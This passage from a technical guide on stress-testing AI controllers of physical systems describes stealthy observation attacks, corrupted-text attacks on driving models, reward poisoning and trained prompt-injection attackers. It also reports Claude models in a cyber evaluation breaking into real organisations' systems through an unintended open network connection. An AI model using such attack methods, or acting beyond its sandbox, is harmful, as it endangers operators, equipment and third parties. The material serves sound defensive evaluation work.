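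The search took a median of 359 pairs of runs per case on these agents, which controlled no machinery. A similar search would take more computation on a system that controls machinery. In the wheat simulation of Kaushik and colleagues, one season takes 964 model calls, so 359 pairs of season-long runs would take about 690,000 calls.

### When the reward stays high

Operators often monitor a controller through its reward, because they already have that number. An attacker can exploit this. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied teams of controllers trained to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. The attacker slightly alters what a few members of the team observe. Zhu and colleagues call an attack effective if it raises the safety cost and stealthy if the reward falls by no more than a tolerated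 amount $\eta_R$:

$$J_C^{\text{attacked}} - J_C^{\text{clean}} > 0, \qquad J_R^{\text{clean}} - J_R^{\text{attacked}} \le \eta_R,$$

where $J_C$ is the expected total safety cost and $J_R$ the expected total reward. In their simulations, the attack raised the safety cost well above the level that earlier attacks reached while the teams kept earning their usual reward. The attacker could see the state of the whole system and knew the algorithms, so this is close to a worst case.

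Unsafe behaviour often earns more reward than safe behaviour. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) proved that an attacker who only tries to increase the reward can push an optimal safe controller over its safety limit, provided the attacker can change the observations enough to raise the reward above what the controller earns without an attack. An optimal safe controller already earns as much as it can within the limit, so it can earn more only by exceeding the limit.

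Regret can also miss a safety violation. For example, suppose a car earns 1 point per metre and has a speed limit of 20 metres per second. The best safe run earns 20 points a second. If a false speed reading makes the car drive at 25 metres per second, it earns 25 points a second, so its regret relative to the best safe run is minus 5 points a second. A tester who looked only at regret would conclude that the attack had improved the controller.

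In closed loop, the tester also has to compare whole runs. If the tester compares each action only with the best one available at that step, a car that an attack has put in a ditch will show no further regret, because no action can help it. As with the success rate, the tester also needs the clean controller's regret, because only the increase is due to the attack.

### How soon, how far and how long

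In a constructed run, a plant vessel has a temperature limit of 80 °C, and an attack lasts from minute 0 to minute 3.

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True temperature (°C) | 76 | 78 | 81 | 84 | 82 | 79 | 81 | 79 | 78 | 77 | 77 |

The first violation comes after 2 minutes. The depth is 4 degrees, and the duration is 4 minutes, counting the readings at minutes 2, 3, 4 and 6. Whether depth or duration matters more depends on the equipment. A seal may fail the moment it reaches 84 °C, while a catalyst may survive that but degrade after an hour at 81 °C. Adding up the degrees above the limit gives 8 degree-minutes here, but 8 degrees for 1 minute or 1 degree for 8 minutes would give the same total.

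The vessel first returns below the limit 2 minutes after the attack stops, but it overheats again a minute later. If recovery means staying within the limit for 3 minutes, it takes 4 minutes. *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) proposed this kind of requirement, which sets both how soon a system must return within its limits and how long it must then stay there. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2022) builds a controller around the requirement and explains why recovery speed alone is misleading. A controller that steers a car aggressively back into its lane returns it sooner but may overshoot and leave the lane on the other side, while a gentler one takes longer but then keeps the car in the lane.

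Their formulas also show how short records distort the result. If the system hasn't recovered when the record ends, the formula returns the time from the attack to the end of the record. For example, if the tester recorded ten minutes after the attack, a run that never recovers has a recovery time of ten minutes. Testers should count such runs separately.

Time to first violation has a similar problem with runs that never cross the limit. Suppose 10 of 100 clean runs cross it, all at 2 seconds. Under attack, the same 10 runs cross at 2 seconds and 10 more cross at 8 seconds. The average time among runs with a violation rises from 2 to 5 seconds, so the attack appears to delay the harm. The tester can avoid this by reporting the share of all runs that have crossed the limit by each moment. Here that share is 10% by 2 seconds in both conditions and 20% by 8 seconds under attack.

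Duration and recovery cannot be measured if the test stops too early. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) describes a closed-loop driving evaluation of 913 scenes in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's driving simulator. The scored part of each run ends at the first collision or departure from the road, which is a sensible way to count how many runs go wrong but leaves out what happens afterwards. The evaluation also counts a collision as the car's fault only if the impact is at its front or side. If an attack made the car brake hard for no reason and the vehicle behind hit it, the collision would not count as the car's fault.

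For collisions, depth is better expressed as speed at impact, which *DriveVLM-RL* also records. Near misses need another measure, because the depth of a violation that didn't happen is zero. A common one is the minimum time to collision, which *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) defines as the lowest value over a run of

$$\text{TTC}(t) = \frac{\text{distance to the vehicle ahead}}{\text{speed at which the gap is closing}}.$$

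A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. The measure fails when the gap isn't closing. Two cars travelling a metre apart at the same motorway speed have an infinite time to collision, although the one behind couldn't avoid a crash if the one in front braked.

### Late decisions and lost work

The share of missed deadlines does not show whether the misses are consecutive. If a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second must make a decision every 200 milliseconds and misses ten of 1,000 deadlines, the share is 1% however the misses are spread. Ten isolated misses may do no harm, but ten in a row leave the vehicle without a new decision for 2 seconds, or 40 metres. The tester should therefore also report the longest run of misses. A simulator that pauses to wait for the model cannot measure either number. *AD²* (2026), a study of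 attacks on driving models, uses a simulator that pauses this way at every step.

Tests have to measure useful work alongside safety, because a controller that does nothing, such as one that never lets a drone take off, breaks few limits. The share of work completed is just as misleading on its own, since a car under attack might finish its route by driving through red lights. A safeguard can also reduce useful work by rejecting good actions.

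Combined scores can rate a safe stop and unsafe driving the same. The driving score in *AD²* is route completion multiplied by a penalty for infractions. A car that stops safely halfway scores $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, and so does one that finishes the route with infractions that halve its score. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) interprets route completion together with the type of failure. If completion falls because the car is often blocked, the attack has mostly made it stop. If completion falls because the car leaves the road or strays from its route, the attack is steering it somewhere dangerous. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example on a motorway.

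### ReasonBreak: corrupted text in two driving models

Many of these problems come up in *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026), which tested two of NVIDIA's driving models, Alpamayo1 (called Alpamayo R1 in the camera-noise study) and the newer Alpamayo1.5. Each model reads a short text instruction as well as camera images. The attacker could corrupt the instruction's spelling, capitalisation and word order, as a faulty speech-to-text system might, but had to preserve its meaning. The images stayed the same, and the attacker had no access to the models' weights.

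In the open-loop test, the researchers tried up to 100 corrupted versions of the text on each of 195 recorded samples and counted a success if any version worked. In the closed-loop test, the models drove through 50 clips in AlpaSim. The software corrupted the text once at random each time it called the model, without searching for a version that worked.

The closed-loop success condition compares the attacked car with the clean one. Let $p_t$ be the attacked car's position at time $t$, $p_t^0$ the clean car's, and $p_t^{\text{ref}}$ the position in the original recording. The attack succeeds if, over some unbroken window $W$ of the run,

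$$\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t \in W}\Big[d\big(p_t, p_t^{\text{ref}}\big) - d\big(p_t^0, p_t^{\text{ref}}\big)\Big] > \delta,$$

where $d$ is distance. The subtraction keeps the attack from getting credit for errors that the model makes anyway, and the window excludes momentary jumps. The default threshold $\delta$ was 0.5 metres. In the sensitivity tests, the excess had to stay above the threshold for at least four steps in a row. For the written explanations, a language model scored how far the meaning had moved from that of the clean explanation.

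| Attack success rate | Alpamayo1 | Alpamayo1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop: path error up by more than 1 m | 33.6% | 11.5% |
| Open loop: explanation changed | 77–89% | 42–63% |
| Closed loop: path more than 0.5 m worse | 72% | 48% |
| Closed loop: path more than 3 m worse | 32% | 20% |
| Closed loop: explanation changed | 48–62% | 40–44% |

The ranges cover different parts of the explanation, such as the object the model mentions and the action it plans. The 89% in the abstract comes from the open-loop test, although the abstract appears to present it as a closed-loop rate for reasoning. The closed-loop range is also uncertain. The main results give 48% to 62% for Alpamayo1, but a table in the appendix gives 78% to 90% for the setting described as the default, and Teymoorianfard and colleagues don't explain the difference. The path results are the same in the main results and the appendix.

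Random corruption succeeded more often in closed loop than a search over 100 versions did in open loop, partly because the closed-loop test used a lower threshold. With a threshold of 1 metre in both tests, the rates for Alpamayo1 are 58% in closed loop and 33.6% in open loop. The remaining gap probably comes from the closed loop itself, where small errors accumulate and each run gives the attack many chances, though the two tests also used different clips and measured path error differently.

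A half-metre excess isn't necessarily a safety violation. The condition compares positions at the same moment, so a car that keeps perfectly to its lane but drives 1 km/h too slowly falls half a metre behind in under two seconds. The condition can also miss large changes. If the clean car is a metre to the left of the recorded path and the attacked car is a metre to the right, the excess is zero even though the attack has moved the car 2 metres.

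Subtracting one clean run does not remove the effect of chance either, because a second clean run would also differ from the first. The tester can measure this effect by scoring the second clean run as if it were an attack. Teymoorianfard and colleagues do not report a rate for clean runs scored this way, so some of the 72% may be ordinary variation between runs.

The apparent harm depends heavily on the measure used. The attack met its path condition in 36 of 50 clips, a 72% success rate, yet Alpamayo1 had only about three or four more collisions than in the clean runs. That increase is serious for misspelled text, but it is far smaller than the success rate suggests. Wrong-lane and off-road events also began about 0.4 to 1.3 seconds earlier on average, though this average leaves out runs with no such event, a weakness described above.

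The off-road results are hard to interpret because Alpamayo1.5 often left the road without any attack. Some attacks reduced the number of off-road events, since changing the path of a car that is already heading off the road may keep it on. Suppose 20 of 50 clean runs leave the road and 18 of 50 attacked runs do. The attack might have kept two cars on the road and driven none off, or it might have kept ten on and driven eight others off. Only a clip-by-clip comparison can distinguish these cases. It would be better to start with clips that the clean model can drive reliably.

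### A changed explanation is a poor measure of danger

*ReasonBreak* reports only a weak correlation between how much a model's explanation of its decision changed and how large its path error was, so comparing explanations may not reveal danger. Sometimes the explanation changed a great deal while the car drove normally, or the path moved a long way with almost no change in the explanation. In open loop, successful attacks on Alpamayo1's explanations came with slightly fewer predicted collisions than the clean text did, while successful attacks on its path raised the collision rate by 5.8 percentage points.

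The camera-noise study by Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggests why. In it, 71% of changed explanations still described the same kind of action, so most of the changes were rewording. A complete rewrite can leave the decision as it was, and replacing one word can turn stopping into proceeding. Among the changed explanations, the amount of text that differed had practically no correlation with the change in path ($r = -0.027$). But the path moved 5.3 times as far on average when the explanation changed as when it didn't. The corrupted text may also affect the path directly, without passing through the explanation.

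A monitor could therefore use a changed explanation as a warning, but a tester shouldn't measure harm by the size of the change. The same goes for the explanation's length. In open loop, the attack at least doubled the length in 24.8% of samples for Alpamayo1 and 10.2% for Alpamayo1.5. Response time rose in proportion to length, but the study doesn't compare it with a control deadline, so we can't tell how many decisions would have come too late.

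When the researchers gave the models harmful instructions in clean text, the models mostly ignored them and path error fell slightly, so the damage came from the corruption of the text rather than its meaning. Longer text also made the attack stronger. Open-loop success against Alpamayo1's path rose from 15.4% with 12 tokens to 53.0% with 51. In-context controllers often read much longer inputs, so testers should vary the length. A simple program that tidied the text before the model read it cut the attack's success rate against explanations from 83.6% to 42.8%, but the researchers didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it.

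The paired comparison also works for in-context controllers if the tester replaces distance from a recorded path with distance from the hazard limit. The rates don't apply to such controllers, because the Alpamayo models learned to drive during training and the attack corrupted an instruction rather than the examples from which an in-context controller learns its task.

### Measures for four kinds of system

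The table suggests what to report for each system, always beside the same figures from matching clean runs.

| System | Count as a violation | Severity and timing | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone scheduling | A sensor near the crew goes more than five steps without a successful collection | Longest gap in readings; time to first violation | Readings delivered from each sensor, since total packet loss hides which one went silent |
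| Driving | Collision, or leaving the road | Speed at impact; minimum time to collision; longest run of missed deadlines | Route completed, with unnecessary stops counted separately |
| Power grid | Line load or voltage outside its rated range | Size and duration of the overload; time to lasting recovery | Share of demand supplied |
| Plant | Temperature or pressure past its limit, or loss of a critical safety function | Depth and duration; time to first violation compared with the operators' response time | Output that meets specification |

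## Matching the attacker to the system under test

The harm measured in a test depends on how good the attacker is. In Wang and Liu's highway test, deliberately chosen changes caused clear harm, but random changes of the same size did not. A result therefore means little unless the tester reports what kind of attacker produced it. The table lists five kinds of attacker, from least to most demanding.

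| Attacker | Access it needs | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Random corruption | Can write to one channel and knows the normal range of its values | None beyond running the trials |
| Fixed attack | Can write to one channel and has an attack that someone prepared earlier | Little, because the attacker reuses it unchanged |
| Learned on another system | Can write to one channel and has a similar controller or a simulator to practise on | Often thousands of practice runs, none of them on the target |
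| Learned on this system | Can practise on the target or an exact copy and see whether each attempt worked | Often thousands of runs on the target or its copy |
| Responds during the run | Can practise on the target or a copy, and during the attack can watch the controller's actions and change the false data between steps | Usually the most, because the attacker has to learn a strategy for changing situations |

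Papers use "adaptive" for several of these. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that machine-learning researchers usually mean an attacker who knows the defence, while security researchers mean one who refines the attack over repeated attempts. The main study below uses the word for an attacker that changes its behaviour within a single run, which "responsive" describes more clearly.

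### Poisoned rewards in a simple learning task

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, compared several of these attackers on the same in-context learner. The learner was a small transformer given a bandit task, a repeated choice among options whose average payoffs it didn't know. An engineer would face a similar task when choosing one of five pump settings each hour and logging the pump's efficiency. In the experiment, the five options had true average payoffs between 0 and 1, with random noise added to each payoff, and a run lasted 500 choices. The transformer's context was an initially empty log of its choices and their payoffs.

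The attacker falsifies some payoffs before they enter the log. If the transformer chooses option $a$ at step $t$ and the true payoff is $\bar r_t$, the log records

$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} \bar r_t + \phi_a & \text{with probability } \varepsilon, \\ \bar r_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\phi_a$ is the amount the attacker adds to or subtracts from the payoff of option $a$, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.4 in the main experiment, so the attacker poisons 40% of steps on average. The attacker wants the true payoffs to be as low as possible and doesn't care which wrong options the transformer chooses. It looks for the shifts $\phi$ that maximise

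$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \bar r_t\Big] - \lambda \max\big(0,\ \lVert\phi\rVert_2 - B\big).$$

The attack budget $B$ is a soft limit on the overall size of the shifts. The attacker may exceed it, but incurs a penalty set by $\lambda$. The main experiment used $B = 3$ and $\lambda = 10$.

That budget is large. Suppose option A has an average payoff of 0.9 and option B has 0.7, and the attacker uses the whole budget to lower A's reported payoffs. The false reports of A then average −2.1, and all reports of A average −0.3. A learner that relies on this average will choose B and lose 0.2 per step, or up to 100 over the run. A range check would reject a payoff of −2.1, but the experiment had no such check.

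Sasnauskas and colleagues trained separate attackers against each learner. Each attacker trained on its task for 20 rounds of 500 steps and adjusted its shifts whenever they lowered the true payoff. It needed access to the true payoffs and the learner's choices, but not to the learner's weights.

### Which learner looks best depends on the attacker

The study compared the transformer with standard bandit methods. Thompson sampling keeps a probability estimate of each option's reward and chooses each option about as often as that option is likely to be the best. UCB (upper confidence bound) chooses the option whose reward could plausibly be the highest. Both have variants designed to withstand false rewards. The table gives the average regret over 500 steps. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167, because the best of the five options has an average reward of 0.83 and a random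 one averages 0.5.

| Learner | No attack | Random attack | Attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 33.9 | 92.5 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |
| UCB with trimmed averages | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |
| Ordinary transformer | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Adversarially trained transformer | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |

Against trained attackers, the adversarially trained transformer has about a quarter of Thompson sampling's regret. Random attack gives the opposite result, with the transformer last among six learners that all score between 32 and 39. A tester who used only random attack would conclude that adversarial training had achieved nothing.

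Thompson sampling does best without an attack and worst against a trained attacker, probably because it treats every logged payoff as accurate. It settles quickly on the best option when the log is correct, but on a bad one when the log is false. The ordinary transformer has some protection because it has learned from many similar tasks what payoffs normally look like, so an average far outside that range may influence it less.

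The adversarially trained transformer has lower regret against the attacker it trained against (24.2) than under random attack (38.7). Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that it learned how attackers distort payoffs and corrects for this when estimating which option is best. Random attacks don't follow the pattern it learned, so the correction probably fails. In a plant, a faulty sensor could therefore do more harm to an adversarially trained controller than the attack it trained against. Testers should keep random corruption in the test even after stronger attacks are available.

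The robust variants of the standard methods barely helped, although the researchers had tuned them for this task. The example with options A and B suggests why. The trimmed version of UCB discards the highest and lowest 40% of the reports for each option. For option A, that removes all the false reports but also the top two-thirds of the honest ones. At the experiment's noise level, the remaining reports average about 0.57, which is still below B's 0.7.

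### Adversarial training and its price

The researchers made the hardened transformer by further training the ordinary one, which had learned to predict the best action from unpoisoned logs. They set up 200 tasks, each with its own attacker. In each round, the transformer chose 500 actions per task while the attackers poisoned its log. The attackers then trained to lower the true payoff, and the transformer trained to name the best action from the poisoned log. After 20 rounds, the researchers tested the transformer with attackers trained against a copy started from a different random seed, so that it couldn't succeed just by memorising its own attackers.

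The extra training took 0.4 hours on one graphics processor, after 3.4 hours of ordinary pretraining. It also requires the best action for each training case, which is harder to obtain than the computing time. A simulator can often provide it, but plant records usually can't. Replacing 30% of the best actions with the second-best action raised regret under attack from 24.2 to 41.2, and regret without an attack from 13.0 to 25.9.

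Training on random corruption is easier than training against learned attackers, but less effective. When attackers trained against Thompson sampling poisoned 10% of steps, the ordinary transformer had a regret of 22.1. Training on random corruption reduced this to 17.4, and training against learned attackers reduced it to 14.4.

Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If a share $p$ of runs is attacked, the expected regret is $11.5 + 47.9p$ for the ordinary transformer and $13.0 + 11.2p$ for the hardened one. The hardened transformer is better on average when $p$ exceeds about 4%. An operator who fears a rare disaster more than a small routine loss would choose it even if attacks were less common.

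### Attackers that respond during the run

The attackers described so far choose their shifts before the run and keep them. In a second experiment, the attacker was itself a transformer that used the learner's past choices and true payoffs to set each false payoff. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained attackers of both kinds for 400 rounds. The attackers in the table's first row trained against Thompson sampling, and those in the other rows trained against a hardened transformer.

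| Learner | No attack | Fixed shifts | Responsive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 9.1 | 94.3 | 104.2 |
| Ordinary transformer | 12.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| Transformer hardened against fixed shifts | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| Transformer hardened against responsive attackers | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |

Hardening against fixed shifts gave almost no protection against a responsive attacker. A fixed shift is the same at step 400 as at step 10, so a model can learn to recognise it and correct for it. A responsive attacker can wait to see which option the model favours and then change the false payoffs. Thompson sampling has no learned correction to evade, and the responsive attacker did little better against it than a fixed shift did. The rise from 94.3 to 104.2 is well within the margin of error of about 27 on the second figure.

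The regret of 88.1 may be too low. The responsive attackers seem to have trained alongside the transformer in the last row and then been transferred to the transformer hardened against fixed shifts. An attacker trained directly against the latter might do more harm.

Hardening against responsive attackers reduced regret under such an attack to 37.1, but regret was higher in the other two conditions. Without an attack it was 21.3 instead of 13.8, although the 21.3 has a margin of 9. Against fixed shifts it was 38.0 instead of 22.8, an increase of two-thirds that Sasnauskas and colleagues call quite small. They suggest training against a mix of both kinds of attacker, which they haven't yet tried.

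### Larger tasks, and the distance to a plant

The study also used two tasks in which, unlike in a bandit task, a choice changes the next situation. The first is a grid of 25 squares with two hidden goals, one worth 1 point per step and the other 2. The second is a simulated 3D room in which the model sees small images and has to find out which of four boxes gives a reward. The table shows the average reward with 40% of steps poisoned; higher is better.

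| Task | Learner | No attack | Attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Ordinary transformer | 306.8 | 143.5 |
| Grid | Hardened transformer | 267.4 | 242.2 |
| Grid | Natural policy gradient | 241.7 | 228.9 |
| 3D room | Ordinary transformer | 110.0 | 70.2 |
| 3D room | Hardened transformer | 112.7 | 104.8 |

Natural policy gradient, a conventional reinforcement-learning method, held up almost as well as the hardened transformer on the grid. However, it needed 100 practice episodes on each new grid, while the transformer learns the task within the episode. In the 3D room, the margins of error are 15 to 24 points, so the benefit under attack is fairly clear, but the difference without an attack is unclear.

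Hardening caused a larger loss on the grid, where it reduced the reward in normal operation by 13%. By the same calculation as before, it improves the reward on average only if attackers poison more than about 29% of episodes. The loss from hardening in one task is therefore a poor predictor of the loss in another.

In one snapshot from the grid training, the attacker raised the reward at the better goal from 2 to 3. The transformer had never seen a reward of 3 in pretraining, and it stayed at a square with a lower reward. After another round of training, the same attack no longer affected it. A tester should therefore include false feedback that is too good as well as too bad.

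These tasks differ greatly from plant control. A wrong move on the grid wastes a few steps but causes no damage, and the study measured lost reward rather than safety violations. The attacker also falsified only the reward, while the transformer still received its correct position. In a plant, one compromised sensor could falsify both the feedback and the query state, as in the heated room. Testers can reuse the experiment's design, but their numbers will probably differ.

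The practice time would also differ. Twenty rounds of 500 steps are 10,000 steps, which would take a week on a heater controller that decides once a minute. The 400 rounds in the second experiment would take over four months. An attacker would have to practise on a simulator, so the tester should ask whether the attacker could obtain or build an accurate enough one.

### When a failed attack proves nothing

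If every attack in a test fails, the attacker may simply have been weak. In *Climbing the Hill*, a study of language models that act as software agents, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that another model reads. When they trained it directly against GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that ran the simulated wheat field, it failed in every test case, even with ten attempts at each. The result was the same for the more resistant GPT-5.6 Terra. They then trained the attacker against a series of increasingly resistant models, after which it succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra.

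The first attacker failed because it had nothing to learn from. This kind of training compares successful attempts with failed ones. If one attempt succeeds with probability $s$, a batch of $K$ attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1 - (1-s)^K - s^K.$$

With eight attempts per batch, fewer than one batch in a thousand is useful when the success probability $s$ is 1 in 10,000, compared with about a third when $s$ is 5%. Practice on weaker models raised $s$ enough for learning to start, but when the first model was poorly chosen, the attacker's success rate against Luna was only 1.4%.

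Many published defences have looked strong because their designers tested them with weak attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences for language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence and given plenty of computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence relied on the attacker not knowing a particular detail. This secrecy added little protection, since an automated search broke the defence in 76% of cases without the detail and in 95% with it. The researchers used different benchmarks for different defences, so the success rates can't be used to rank them. NIST describes a similar case from its own testing, in which an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but attacks succeeded far more often once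 testers developed new ones for that model.

A model can also do well against the attacker it trained with and badly against another. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that trained against many defending models while they trained to resist it. OpenAI then used the attacker's prompt injections to train the GPT-5.6 models, and GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of its direct injections. Yin and colleagues' much smaller attacker still succeeded often against Luna and Terra. The two results don't conflict, because they involve different models and different kinds of injection, but they suggest that the 0.05% applies mainly to the attacks it was measured on, much as the regret of 22.8 applied only to fixed shifts.

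The best available attacker also changes quickly. In the 2025 study, people working together broke every case in a selected set, while an automated search broke 69% of them. By July 2026, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of another set of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. A test report should therefore give the version and date of both the attacker and the controller.

Before relying on an attack success rate of zero, the tester should check that the attacker can succeed. The tester can, for example, run it against a weakened copy of the controller, such as one without adversarial training. If the attack fails there too, the zero is not evidence that the real controller is robust.

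### How well attacks transfer

An attack that transfers from another system requires no training on the target, so many more people can use it. Yin and colleagues tested their attacker on six language models it had not trained against. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 21.8% of cases against the most resistant model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and in 95.4% against the least resistant. Training the attacker further against one of the six, Muse Spark 1.2, raised its success rate on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%. With no more training, it then succeeded in 73.9% of cases against the model's next version, so an operator can't assume that a model update makes earlier attacks harmless.

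OpenAI also tested whether attacks practised in simulation would work on a real system. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office, then attacked the real one. It achieved all three of its aims, which were to cut the price of an expensive item, order a new item and offer it far too cheaply, and cancel another customer's order. The simulation closely matched the real system, which probably helped. An attacker with a good simulator of a plant could use the same method, although this test put no moving equipment at risk.

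Anwar and colleagues' attacks transferred less well between larger transformers, perhaps because each attack was a fixed set of numbers. Yin and colleagues transferred a trained attacker that can write a new attack for each case, which may work more easily on a new target.

Fixed numbers can also transfer between systems that share a weakness. In the bandit task, attackers trained against Thompson sampling gave the ordinary transformer a regret of 62.0, about the same as the 59.4 from attackers trained against the transformer itself. Making the best option look bad harms almost any learner that relies on the log. For controllers, a tester might expect attacks that misrepresent the plant to transfer better than attacks that exploit one model's quirks.

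### When to stop searching

No test can try every attack, so the tester needs a rule for when to stop. A single success rate doesn't show how much effort the attacker needed. It is better to plot harm against effort, measured in practice runs, queries or hours, and to state whether harm was still rising when testing stopped.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, studied the simplest form of effort, which is trying again. Let $S(n)$ be the share of cases in which at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds. For larger numbers of attempts $N$, they derive

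$$1 - S(N) \approx \big(1 - S(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ depends on how much the cases differ in difficulty. If an attack has succeeded in 40% of cases after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the formula predicts 70% after 1,000. The tester would gain less than two percentage points from ten more attempts and might think the curve had flattened. Each doubling of effort is a better check than a few extra attempts.

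In tests on two older language models, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per case to predict the result of 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method was off by 12 points. It assumes that each case's measured success rate is exact, so it treats a case with no success in 100 attempts as impossible to break. Feng and colleagues' formula assumes that attempts are independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than it predicts.

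The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts, so a tester who tries each case only once may drop the more dangerous attack. Against one of the models, random changes to the text succeeded less often than a trained attacker on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded in 93% of cases and the trained attacker in 75%.

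Repeated attempts aren't always possible on a real machine, where the first failure may alert the operator. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes attacks that succeed at least once in a series from those that succeed every time. An attack that works in 20% of independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but almost no chance of succeeding in all ten. The tester should also report the success rate of a single attempt, because that is what matters to an attacker who gets only one.

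A flat curve can mean that the attacker got stuck. Sasnauskas and colleagues' results contain two signs of this:

- Attackers trained against a hardened transformer gave Thompson sampling a regret of 106.3, more than the 94.3 from the attackers trained against Thompson sampling itself.
- Raising the attack budget from 3 to 5 lowered Thompson sampling's regret from 94 to 65. An attacker with the larger budget could have used the same shifts as before, so its search must have missed them.

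A trained attacker may also keep reusing a few strategies. He et al. compared two trained attackers on the same small language model. One broke 69% of the training tasks and the other 33%, but training the model on the more successful attacker's examples left it less robust. The most effective of three new attacks then succeeded 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% after training on the other attacker's examples. There were only 40 test cases, but the less successful attacker also produced better training data in two of three further comparisons. The likely reason is that both attackers kept rewording a few strategies. Their collections of successful attacks grew during training but explained new attacks hardly any better. Testing with a second attacker of a different kind may therefore reveal more than running the first for longer.

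A workable rule is to keep doubling the attacker's effort until two doublings in a row raise the measured harm by less than a margin set beforehand, and to require this for at least two kinds of attacker. The table gives invented violation rates for a plant controller.

| Practice runs | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | 0% |
| 200 | 11% | 0% |
| 400 | 13% | 0% |
| 800 | 13% | 9% |
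| 1,600 | 14% | 22% |

With a margin of 2 percentage points, attacker A's curve has flattened by 1,600 practice runs, and a tester who used only A would report a violation rate of 14%. Attacker B looked harmless for the first 400 runs but was still improving at 1,600. If the money runs out at that point, the result to report is a violation rate of at least 22% after 1,600 practice runs, with the curve still rising.

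The operator can then compare that effort with the effort a real attacker could make. A public contest that NIST helped analyse drew more than 250,000 attack attempts from over 400 people against 13 language models. Few plants would attract so many attackers, but once someone publishes a working attack, others can use it without repeating the search.

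## Running the trials and reading the counts

A violation rate of 14% can come from 7 failures in 50 runs or from 700 in 5,000, and the attack may have caused all of those failures or only some. To interpret the rate, the tester needs to separate the attack's effect from other causes and calculate how much the count could vary by chance.

### Isolating the simulator and fixing the conditions

Attack trials produce dangerous commands on purpose, so the simulator must have no route to real equipment or the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of hacking ability in which Claude models were told in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic discovered this only when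 it went back through 141,006 old runs, and it later counted a fourth incident with the same cause. Checking every network path beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. For a plant controller, the tester can try to reach the internet and the plant's network from inside the test machine, and start the trials only when both attempts fail.

The tester then freezes everything that could change the result: the model version, the software that assembles the context, the safeguards, the hazard limit, the attack budget and the number of trials. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network for AI testing, advises recording which company serves the model as well, because two providers can run the same model with different context lengths. This matters especially for an in-context controller,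 since the demonstrations may not fit in a shorter context. The guidance also recommends starting with small runs to catch bugs before they spoil the full test. It does not cover adversarial testing, but both recommendations apply equally well there.

The log for each step should include the full context, the true and reported sensor values, the model's output, the command that reached the equipment, each safeguard's decision, and the time of each event. Without both the output and the command, nobody can tell whether the model behaved well or a safeguard intervened.

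### Matched starts and repeated runs

Matching each attacked run with a clean one, down to the context and stored memory, narrows the uncertainty about how much harm the attack caused. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, works out how much this helps. A seed is the number that starts a simulator's random-number generator, so two runs with the same seed can meet the same disturbances. If the attacked and clean results have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ and correlation $\rho$, the average difference over $n$ pairs has variance

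$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}{n}.$$

With unmatched runs, the correlation is zero and the last term disappears. If the standard deviations are equal and the correlation is 0.9, ten matched pairs estimate the difference as precisely as a hundred unmatched pairs. In Sharma's example, an economic simulation with 22 seeds, a policy changed a measure of wealth inequality by −0.039. The 95% interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with matching and from −0.097 to 0.018 without it, so only the matched analysis showed the direction of the effect.

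Paired runs can easily stop matching if the simulator draws random numbers as it needs them, because one extra action by the controller can shift every later draw and give the two runs different weather. Generating the weather, sensor noise and equipment faults beforehand avoids this.

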